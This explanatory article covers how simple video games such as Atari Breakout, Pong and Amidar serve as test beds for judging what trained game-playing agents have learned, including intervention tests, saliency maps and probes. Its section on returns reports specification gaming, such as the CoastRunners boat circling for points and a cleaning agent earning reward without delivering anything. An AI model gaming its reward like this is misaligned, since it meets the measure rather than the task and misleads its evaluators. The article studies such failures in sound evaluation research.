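# Simple video games as test beds for judging what a learned agent does

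## What a small game lets an evaluator know

Simple video games have served as test beds for artificial intelligence since the early 2010s. A researcher trains a program to play one, usually by trial and error with points as the reward, and the final score shows how well it plays. Researchers usually also describe trained players in psychological terms, saying that the program wants the coin, plans ahead, or keeps its eye on the ball. These descriptions are useful because researchers can use them to predict behaviour in untested situations. They are also easy to get wrong, since a player that follows the ball and one that has learned a sequence of moves that happens to work can look identical on the screen.

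A small game lets an evaluator test a description of an agent, such as "it wants the coin." The game's program stores the position of every object and applies every rule exactly, so the evaluator can move the coin, leave everything else as it was, and run the game a thousand more times with very little computation. If the description is right, the agent should head for the coin's new position.

### From the Atari console to a ten-by-ten grid

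*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software behind much of this work. The software wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a learning program can play dozens of the console's games through one interface. The program receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and sends back one of 18 joystick inputs. The team wanted games designed by outsiders, because researchers who write their own test problems may favour problems that suit their methods.

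Learning from those screens takes a lot of computation. Young and Tian (2019), in *MinAtar*, pointed out that an Atari player must work out both what the pixels depict and what to do about it. Many research questions concern only the second problem, but the first adds a great deal of computation. As a result, experimenters rarely trained an agent from more than five random starting points, which is often too few to tell an effect from luck. Young and Tian therefore rebuilt five Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. This let them do 30 *training runs*, meaning complete trainings from scratch, for each combination of algorithm and game.

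In one version of Breakout, a paddle slides along the bottom of a grid, a ball travels diagonally, and three rows of bricks sit near the top. The *agent* is the system that receives information from the game and chooses how to move the paddle. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps this information to actions. After each action the game gives a *reward*, which here is 1 if the ball has just broken a brick and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one play from the start until the ball hits the bottom. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so an agent that breaks 14 bricks before it misses has a return of 14.

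The *state* is everything the game program stores at a given moment, and the *observation* is the part the agent sees. In this Breakout the observation is a stack of ten-by-ten grids of zeros and ones, with one grid each for the paddle, the ball, the bricks and a trail marking where the ball has just been, so a single frame shows the ball's direction. Young and Tian count Breakout as the only one of their five games whose observation includes everything relevant. The other four omit facts such as the timing of an enemy's next move, and it would be unfair to conclude that an agent ignores information it was never given.

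### Four kinds of ground truth

*Ground truth* means facts about a game that an evaluator can read or compute from its program instead of inferring them from the screen. A small game can provide ground truth about its exact state, its rules, its reward and, if it is small enough, the best possible play. Atari games supply the reward but little else in usable form. This matters because many claims about agents rest on Atari games.

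The Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, which researchers have often treated as the game's complete state. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, showed that these bytes are incomplete for six games, including Breakout and Pong. These games use a rotating paddle controller whose current position is stored outside the console's memory, and the Arcade Learning Environment's public interface did not expose it either. The bytes also come without labels. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented disassemblies (machine code turned back into readable instructions) to identify what the bytes held, and labelled 308 variables across 22 games. Breakout has 35 of these, including one for the paddle, two for the ball and many for details such as whether a particular brick still stands. *OCAtari*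 (2023) notes that even a labelled position may differ from the visible one, because a game may add an offset when it draws an object. An evaluator using MinAtar avoids these problems because its grids are already labelled.

The rules of a purpose-built game can be short enough to read at a glance. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, built a test bed on PuzzleScript, a language for writing small tile-based puzzles. In it, the mechanics of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates onto targets, take one line:

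`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

A small game can state a rule in one line, such as "if the player moves towards a crate in the next cell, the crate moves the same way". An evaluator can alter that line and know exactly what has changed. Atari's rules sit in machine code on the cartridge, and *HackAtari* (2024) notes that the environments do not openly provide source code. It instead overwrites memory cells while the game runs, for instance to recolour cars or freeze an opponent. Altering a rule and overwriting memory are both *state interventions*, deliberate changes to the game's state or rules that an evaluator makes to see how the agent's behaviour changes. Overwriting memory is clumsier because somebody first has to discover what each cell controls.

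The reward is the only thing Atari games provide cleanly. The Arcade Learning Environment reads the score from known locations in memory and, for most games, returns the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward. An evaluator therefore knows exactly what training encouraged, even if the designers hoped to encourage something else.

An evaluator can also know the best play. In a grid maze, a search algorithm can compute the shortest route from every cell, so the evaluator can mark each move as right or wrong, as well as the whole episode. For puzzles, breadth-first search tries every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence and so on, so the first solution it finds is also a shortest one. But even with the million nodes per level that Earle and colleagues allowed, breadth-first search completely solved only half of a selected set of games. It struggled most where each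 step can flip a cell of the grid, because the number of possible positions grows so quickly.

Exhaustive search is infeasible for a full Atari game. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that with 18 actions at 60 frames a second, looking one second ahead takes 18<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>75</sup>, simulation steps. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) enumerated every state for 155 game environments, 67 of them from Atari. But episodes in these environments last only 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable. They note that for many full-length environments, even the number of states is unknown.

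### What a high return leaves open

The Arcade Learning Environment came with three deliberately simple baseline players. Random picks a random action on every frame. Const repeats one action for the whole episode, and its published score is that of the best-scoring action. Perturb repeats a fixed action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learning agents of 2012 beat all three baselines in 40 of 55 games.

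In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road full of cars, the best learner averaged 19.1 points, fewer than Const (21.0) and Perturb (22.5), neither of which uses the screen. Compared only with Random, which scored 0.0, the learner would seem to have picked up some skill at dodging traffic. In Tennis the best policy was to do nothing, since a player who never serves never loses a point. Those learners were weak by later standards, but the comparison is still needed, because a return means little until one knows what a policy with no relevant ability would have scored.

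Perfect play can also mislead an evaluator. For each of their 155 environments, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the average return from each action if all later moves were random. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest average plays optimally, without considering its own later choices. An optimal return in one of those games is therefore poor evidence that an agent plans, even if its play looks purposeful.

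The points may also fail to track the achievement that the designers cared about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where this happened. The best known is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for knocking over targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course.

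An evaluator who sees only the return cannot detect this. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives an example from a small gridworld, where two cleaning agents each collected 23 points of the stand-in reward used in training. One had delivered nothing, and its true reward, which the game tracked separately, was 0. The other had trained under an added constraint and had a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. The figures come from a single final play by each agent, so they show that agents with equal scores can behave differently, but not how often this happens.

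### Two rules in a corridor

The difficulty is clearest in a game small enough to work out by hand, such as a corridor of five cells. The agent starts in the middle cell, and each action moves it one cell left or right. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within two moves. In training, the goal is always in the rightmost cell.

The policies "go to the goal" and "always move right" both earn the maximum training score. They choose the same action in every situation that training produces, so training scores cannot distinguish them. The right-hand end is a *proxy* for the goal, a feature that coincides with the goal in training but that an evaluator can separate from it.

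The natural test is to put the goal at random in any of the four cells other than the start. "Always move right" still succeeds half the time, because two of those cells lie in its path. This 50% is an *accidental-success baseline*, the success rate of a policy that ignores the goal being tested. An evaluator who hasn't calculated it in advance might mistake 50% for partial understanding. Putting goals only on the left gives a much clearer result, because "always move right" then always fails.

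| Policy | Goal at the right end (training) | Goal in any of the other four cells | Goal on the left only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always move right | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each move | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The coin-tossing policy shows how often random moves reach the goal, which depends on how many moves the game allows. With unlimited moves, a coin-tosser would eventually reach the goal wherever it was, and every entry in the last row would be 100%.

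Pooling the two sides also hides any difference between them. An agent that scores 75% with the goal in a random cell might reach every goal on the right and half of those on the left, or three-quarters of the goals on each side. Only separate scores for left and right would distinguish these cases.

Suppose an agent scores zero when the goal is on the left. It may be competently pursuing the wrong goal by going to the right-hand end every time, or it may be wandering around the middle because the unfamiliar layout has broken its policy. A well-known experiment with a moved coin in the platform game CoinRun depends on that difference. A score of 100% is also ambiguous, because the test rules out only the alternative policies that somebody designed it to detect. If the goal is the only green cell in the corridor, then "go to the green cell" passes every version of the test so far. To distinguish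 that policy from going to the goal, an evaluator has to add a green cell that is not the goal.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside the network

The corridor test yields *behavioural evidence*, which is the actions an agent takes when an evaluator alters its conditions. *Internal evidence* comes from the network that computes those actions and takes three main forms. A *saliency map* shows which parts of an observation most affect the network's output, typically as a heat map over the game screen. A *probe* is a simple model that an evaluator trains to read a chosen fact, such as the ball's position, from the network's *activations* (the numbers its internal units take for a given input). An *activation intervention* changes those numbers to test whether they influence what the agent does.

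Exact game state is useful for testing probes because it supplies the correct answer for every frame. Anand and colleagues trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of a network's activations, to recover the Atari variables they had labelled. On Breakout, a network trained on the game's screens with the team's own method scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A network with random, untrained weights scored 0.51, and always guessing the most common value scored 0.17. Probe results therefore need a baseline, as game scores do, since a probe can recover a fair amount about the ball and the bricks from an untrained network just because the picture passes through it.

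Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) present both sorts of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that moved through mazes given to it as text. The team used search to find the optimal moves. For the behavioural evidence, they placed a key in a maze that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of plays, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The description "it goes to the goal" was therefore nearly right, but it left out the agent's tendency to move towards useless keys.

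The internal evidence helps explain why the agent errs. A wrong move might come from weak pursuit of the goal or from a mistaken picture of the maze. The team trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, and it got around 70% of the cells right. On average, about 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been optimal in the reconstructed maze. Some of that agreement must be luck, since there are only four moves to choose from and often more than one is optimal. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors come from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal, which move counts alone could not have shown.

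It is less clear whether the agent uses the map to choose its moves, and Arghal and colleagues leave the question open. They replaced the model's activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of position from which the probe had read the map, had no effect on the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model named its move.

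## Breakout and Amidar: testing claims about strategy and attention

In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned Atari games from only the screen and the score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about the work, reported that DQN had beaten earlier methods in 43 of 49 games and had sometimes found "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". The post's example was Breakout, in which DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall and send the ball through to the back, where it bounced around and broke bricks.

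Zahavy and colleagues described the strategy in more detail in *Graying the black box* (2016), which sorted moments of play into clusters according to how DQN represented them internally. In some clusters the agent was carving a tunnel on the left, and its estimate of future reward rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. They concluded that the agent had a two-stage policy of carving the tunnel and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) that a different agent entered and left a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

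All of this evidence came from agents playing the ordinary game, where it could be explained just as well by a habit of sending the ball to one part of the wall. Enough hits in one place make a hole, and the agent scores points when the ball goes through, whether or not it was aiming for a hole. Researchers can test the two explanations by giving the agent a board with an almost finished tunnel in an unusual place. An agent that aims for tunnels should finish it quickly, while an agent with a habit should keep hitting its usual spot.

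### A Breakout that can stop and resume

Such a board was hard to set up because the console's memory is unlabelled. Researchers using the Arcade Learning Environment would have had to work out which bytes held the bricks, then change them without disrupting the rest of the game. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) called the tunnelling claim untestable in that setup without extensive reverse engineering. As *HackAtari* later showed, the obstacle was mainly the amount of work, but in 2018 that was enough to keep the claim untested.

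Toybox contains rewritten versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man in which the player tries to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. An experimenter can pause a Toybox game at any frame, export the state in readable form, delete a brick or move an enemy, and resume play from the edited state. Agents can train and play in Toybox just as they do in the emulator. In a longer paper also called *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) ran Breakout at 230,000 frames a second on a laptop, compared with 52,000 for the emulated original.

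A rewritten game is useful for testing claims about Atari agents only if it resembles the Atari game. Tosch and colleagues could not copy the originals exactly. They had no source code or formal specification, and the informal descriptions contained errors (the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that does not exist). It is also extremely hard to work out a complicated program just by watching it run. Comparing the two versions frame by frame would therefore always show differences, and it would be unclear which mattered.

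The team instead compared agents. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of three standard algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO), varying only the random seed. Each of the thirty agents played thirty games. Scores in Toybox and in the emulator were similar, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order. The exception was Space Invaders, where the scores were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level. One ACKTR run in Breakout produced an agent that averaged under 2 points in every trial, which is a good reason not to judge an algorithm by a single run.

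This check is sensible but limited, because two agents can earn the same score in different ways. Strictly, results from Toybox apply only to agents playing Toybox. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a more recent rebuild of the console itself, which matches a reference emulator byte for byte in memory and pixel for pixel on screen across 64 games. It can match the emulator this closely because it runs the original cartridge code, whereas Toybox and the newer JAXAtari reimplement each game's logic. But running the original code means that the bricks and enemies are once again unlabelled bytes.

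### Seventy-two launches and a nearly finished tunnel

The first tests in Breakout measured basic skill. An agent that has learned the game should be able to return the ball whatever its direction, so Foley and colleagues varied the angle of the first launch in steps of 5 degrees, for a total of 72 angles. Training had included only a few of these. Each agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and they repeated every condition 30 times.

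The agents coped well, though their results varied a lot between attempts. Foley and colleagues report that an agent trained for 50 million steps cleared the whole level at least once from each launch angle. That must exclude horizontal launches, where nobody could score because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side for ever. With vertical launches, the agent sometimes kept hitting the ball with the exact centre of the paddle, sending it straight up and down without breaking anything more. A person would soon try something else. The agent's ability to return the ball therefore did not show that it was trying to clear the wall.

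Foley and colleagues also left a single brick on the board and timed how long the agents took to hit it. The agents hit some bricks in about 20 steps and others in about 400, with no obvious pattern in where the slow ones were. An agent trained five times as long as the other hit many more bricks quickly, but took just as long on its slowest bricks.

For the tunnelling test, the experimenters took each brick on the board in turn, removed all the other bricks in its column, and measured the median number of steps before the remaining brick fell. If an agent could use tunnels in general, the times should have been short everywhere, or at least similar on the left and right. They were short only in particular places. The agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the board, and the one trained for 50 million steps favoured the centre column. Tosch and colleagues report a similar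 result. One central column fell very quickly, the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left fell a little more slowly, and all the others took about equally long. They also saw, when watching the games, that the ball went to predictable places regardless of where the bricks were.

Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that their agents exploit tunnels, and for those agents the conclusion seems right. When the wall had a single thin column, the agents kept sending the ball to their usual spots, which looks much more like habit than confusion. If they had merely been confused because the wall was unlike anything in training, they should also have become worse at returning the ball.

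The test does not rule out a narrower claim. An agent may favour a spot because making holes there led to high scores during training. In that case the agent does benefit from tunnelling, and training did reinforce it, but the agent has learned to make one particular tunnel without learning what tunnels are for in general. The test also involved very few agents, all trained with PPO, while the original claim was about DQN.

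### Enemies that run on a timetable

In Amidar, the claim to test was that an agent has learned to avoid enemies. Tosch and colleagues realised that the obvious experiment, putting an enemy in the agent's path to see whether the agent turns away, would not test this claim in this game.

Observations of the original Amidar suggest that its enemies move in fixed loops, probably stored as a lookup table, a list of positions with one entry for each moment. The game takes an enemy's next position from the table, regardless of where the enemy is now. Suppose an experimenter drags an enemy from position 40 to a spot beside the player. On the next frame, the enemy jumps back to its loop at position 41, so the danger lasts only one frame. An agent that carries on as before may be ignoring enemies, or it may have had nothing to avoid.

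So the team changed the rule that moves the enemies, and compared four versions:

- the lookup table, on which the agent had trained;
- "Amidar movement", the rule that people usually attribute to the game, in which an enemy travels diagonally and reverses its vertical or horizontal direction at the edges of the board;
- random movement, with a new direction chosen at each junction;
- pursuit, where an enemy wanders until it has the player in its line of sight and then moves towards it.

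Under the last three rules, an enemy that the experimenters move continues from its new position. They then started all the enemies close to the player. The agent, trained with A2C, did surprisingly well. It was using its jumps, which let a player pass an enemy unharmed, at the start of the game. When the experimenters disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under all three unfamiliar rules. Disabling jumping had made little difference when the enemies started in their normal places.

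The researchers suggested that agents may have memorised enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. The agent's survival under the lookup table does not count against this interpretation, because the crowd of enemies disperses as soon as the game consults the table. However, the result comes from a single agent, and dying in an ambush is weak evidence about ordinary avoidance, because even a player that sees the enemies perfectly well may have no way out. A stronger test would compare the agent with the best possible play from the same position.

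Their Space Invaders experiment shows why such comparisons are needed. The team removed two of the three shields that protect the player and checked whether the agent sheltered more under the remaining one. The agent kept to its usual places. But in their version of the game, even random actions could earn a fairly good score, so the agent may have had little reason to learn to shelter.

### How to compute a saliency map

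These tests use only the network's inputs and outputs. Saliency maps seem to offer a more direct view of the network, and researchers have relied on them heavily for claims about what an agent attends to. The network in these agents takes a frame and computes a score for each possible action, and usually also a *value*, which is its estimate of the reward still to come.

A *Jacobian map* shows how sensitive these outputs are to each pixel in the frame. For each pixel, the researcher computes the derivative of an output, which is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, and the map displays their sizes. The method is fast and has an exact mathematical meaning, but Greydanus and colleagues found the maps hard to interpret. They suggested that this is because the pixel changes that affect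 the output most need not look like anything that happens in the game.

They proposed the *perturbation map*, which measures the effect of hiding a small area:

1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame.
2. Pick a point, and blend the copy into the original around it. If *M* is a mask that is close to 1 at the point and fades to 0 a few pixels away, each pixel of the new frame is *original* × (1 − *M*) + *blurred* × *M*.
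3. Run the network on the original frame and on the altered one, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Take the change in each action's score, square it, add up the squares and halve the total. This is the saliency of the point.
5. Repeat for points spaced five pixels apart, and enlarge the result to cover the screen.

Suppose the network scores left, stay and right at 1.0, 0.2 and 2.0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.5, 0.2 and 1.2. The changes are 0.5, 0 and −0.8, so the ball's saliency is (0.25 + 0 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.445. If blurring an empty corner changes one score by 0.1, the corner's saliency is 0.005. The ball therefore appears bright on the map and the corner appears dark. A second map uses changes in the value estimate in the same way. Greydanus and colleagues coloured the action map blue and the value map red.

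To make an *object map*, software searches the frame for the known shapes of objects, such as enemies, paints over one whole object with the background colour, and measures how the network's estimates of each action's value change.

All of these methods change the image but not the state of the game. Breakout never draws a screen with a smudge in place of the ball, so training gave the network no reason to respond sensibly to one. Moving the ball in Toybox changes the state itself, and the game then draws a proper screen for it.

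### The case for the maps

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to infer the strategies of strong agents. Their Breakout agent's value network was fairly inactive at first. Twenty frames later it became sensitive to the far left of the wall, and it stayed so for the next 70 frames while the tunnel formed, which they called "tunneling mode". They also inferred that a Space Invaders agent picked out individual targets, and that a Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle while preparing its winning shot.

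Their best evidence came from an experiment where they knew which agents had useful hints. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the move an expert agent would make, and trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints in view. They trained control agents the same way, but with random hints. Both kinds reached or passed human-level scores in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, with the hint pixels lighting up for the agents that had learned to cheat.

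The maps also helped non-experts. The team showed 31 students videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% after the plain videos to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

The hint experiment is good evidence that maps can help people notice that something is wrong, but weaker evidence that people can read strategies from them. It confirms that a map can correctly show which pixels a network depends on when the dependence is strong and confined to one place. It didn't test claims about what the agent does with that information, such as "The agent is in tunnelling mode." Anyone who suspected the hints could also have exposed them easily without a map, by scrambling those pixels and watching the score.

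### From a bright patch to a claim that can fail

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first counted how often researchers tested the claims they based on saliency maps. In a set of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about agents' behaviour, making 46 claims in all. Forty of these tried to explain the behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test even in principle, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

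To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues split them into three parts, which are that certain objects are salient, that the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and that this representation results in a certain behaviour. They could then use Toybox to change the objects while keeping what mattered about them. If the agent has the representation, the saliency should follow these changes. They tried this on agents trained with A2C, once in Breakout and twice in Amidar, using all three kinds of map.

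In Breakout, the bricks around a tunnel were bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the team slid the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel's saliency faded when they moved it left and grew when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well, or mirroring the scene, did not restore the original saliency pattern. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so it could not be a sign that the agent had a general concept of tunnels.

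This result alone could mean that the agent has no such concept or that the saliency map is a poor guide to the concepts the agent has. The team measured saliency here but not where the agent hit the ball. The earlier tunnel test partly makes up for this, because it measured hits and also found a strong dependence on location.

The second case began with the odd finding that the displayed score in Amidar was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent might have been using the score to guide its route, which is possible because the game is so predictable that a given score always comes up at about the same point. The team altered the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They followed play for 1,000 steps and averaged over 50 samples.

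The agent's reward fell by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early, so the score did matter, as the saliency map had indicated. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every condition, so it couldn't be used to predict which changes would lower the reward. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper's main text reports only one of the four correlations as significant, while its appendix table gives three of them p-values below 0.001. All four are weak regardless, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

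In the third case, enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close to the player, which might suggest that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. The team measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of play, then moved the enemies nearer and farther and measured again. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies were more salient.

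| Kind of map | Correlations for the five enemies in ordinary play | Correlations after moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Jacobian | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 |

In ordinary play, the perturbation maps showed a modest correlation with distance, in the expected direction for all five enemies, although Atrey and colleagues summarise the results as no correlation for any of the maps. The correlation largely disappeared when the experimenters set the distance themselves. Something else in the game must have varied along with distance, and a researcher who had only watched ordinary play would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

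This is why they call saliency maps exploratory. A map can suggest that the score or an enemy is worth investigating, but finding out what the agent does with it takes an experiment on the game. They did not retest the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which had a memory of earlier frames that theirs lacked, and they describe their choice of agent as arbitrary because their focus was the method. Greydanus and colleagues had also written that a satisfying explanation would need many techniques. The two groups mostly disagree about how much anyone may conclude before trying the other techniques.

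### What changed after 2019

Later researchers tested the maps themselves. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods of making these maps on four Atari games. They checked whether each map depended on what the network had learned, since a map that looks the same after the network's parameters are scrambled can reveal little about training. They also checked whether degrading the parts of the frame that a map marked as important changed the agent's decisions.

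Maier and colleagues think the problem is more basic. Nobody knows the true mechanism inside a trained network, so nobody can tell whether a map of it is right. Greydanus and colleagues could verify a map only where they had built in the answer themselves. The console that Maier and colleagues rebuilt is meant to provide known answers, because every operation in it is known, and it also allows the derivatives that Jacobian maps need. So far they have demonstrated this on the path from joystick to screen, which shows that such tests are feasible but not yet which map methods pass them.

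In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) still used saliency maps but added the experiments that Atrey and colleagues had asked for. They summed saliency over whole objects, averaged it over a fixed set of 50 frames, and compared ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, and about 20% in those trained with A2C or PPO. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the upper wall, which together covered about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

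Here the maps supported a testable prediction, and it held. The result also slightly reopens the question of tunnels, because DeepMind's original claim was about DQN, while Foley and colleagues had tested PPO agents and Atrey and colleagues A2C agents. On this evidence, those two kinds of agent depend least on the bricks. DQN's loss of the ability to play when the bricks change colour does not show that it aims at holes in the wall, since a network can depend on brick colour in many ways. Testing that would require giving DQN agents the same boards with nearly finished tunnels.

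## Pong and simplified Atari games: the right action for the wrong reason

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down the right side of the screen, and the game's own program moves a paddle on the left. A side scores a point when it gets the ball past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the result as the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21. Well-trained agents finish close to 20, and to someone watching, they appear to follow the ball and move to meet it.

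An agent can also get the same result by reading the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The program moves that paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so the two are nearly always level. The paddle's height is a *shortcut*, a cue that yields the right action in training without being what makes the action right. In Pong, the right move depends on where the ball is going, which the opponent's paddle cannot affect once the ball has left it.

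### A decision that left out the ball

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) came across the shortcut while building SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. Software gives a SCoBot a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations. After training, the team converts the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

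The team could therefore pick a moment of play and follow the questions that led to the agent's move. In Pong, the questions were about the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball. The researchers found a correlation above 0.99 between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball. They also noticed that the ball flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

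They then made the opponent invisible while it carried on playing. The SCoBots and ordinary agents that learned from pixels with PPO fell to about the level of random play, and DQN agents showed similar drops.

Saliency maps had not revealed this. For the pixel agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the only things that move in Pong. Someone who expected the agent to watch the ball would have taken the highlighted ball as confirmation. The maps may still have been accurate, because an agent that reads the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle would be expected to produce highlights on both. To find out which one the agent follows, an experimenter has to make their heights differ, which they almost never do in ordinary Pong.

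Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The repaired agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the unrepaired ones, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Passing that second test means little, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position cannot tell the two versions apart. But the score in ordinary Pong shows that an agent can play well without seeing the opponent, so the agents that failed had lost information they did not need.

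### Holding the opponent still

Hiding the opponent is a crude test for an agent that learns from pixels. Training never produced a screen with one paddle, so the network may fail just because the picture is strange. A variation with a "lazy enemy" keeps everything visible. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain how they produce it with HackAtari, their tool for altering Atari games through the console's memory:

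1. Find the memory cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. A positive value means that the ball is moving right, towards the agent.
2. Check this cell as the game runs.
3. While the value is positive, overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. This cancels whatever movement the game has just given it.
4. When the agent returns the ball, the value turns negative. Stop overwriting, and the opponent chases the ball as usual.

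The opponent's paddle thus stays still exactly when its height would have helped the agent. A player who watches the ball is no worse off and probably benefits slightly, because the opponent starts chasing the ball each time from wherever it last stopped.

The team tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels against the lazy opponent, and five did much worse than in ordinary Pong. The PPO agents went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, and the DQN agents from winning by 19 to losing by 15. Random play scores −20.6, so the PPO agents lost about 85% of their advantage over random moves. The exception was IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Its agents scored 9 in ordinary Pong and 6 against the lazy opponent, a difference small enough to be chance. They were weaker players in ordinary Pong, but they show that an agent can learn the game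 from pixels without depending on the opponent.

### Easier games, lower scores

The same paper extends the test to many other games. Researchers already knew that agents often fail when a game changes, but a lower score is hard to interpret if the new game is also harder. Delfosse and colleagues therefore chose mostly changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. They argue that if an agent had learned the skills the game requires, its score should hold steady or rise, so a fall would mean that it had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

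They tested DQN, three of its relatives (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA on 17 games. The paper lists 32 variations, although its main text once gives 30. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, about 39 days of non-stop play, and had no practice on the variations. The team combined results across games using a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1. IMPALA lost 0.5, and the other five algorithms lost between 1.0 and 1.4.

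To check that the changes made the games easier, the team recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained after the team excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble (the paper gives 134 in one place). Each person practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15.

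Average human scores rose on 13 games. They fell slightly on Bankheist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and by about a third on Ms Pacman, where it changes the maze. The table gives typical scores for eight of the games, with the ordinary game before the arrow and the variation after it.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
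| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
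| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 335 → 266 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms Pacman: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |

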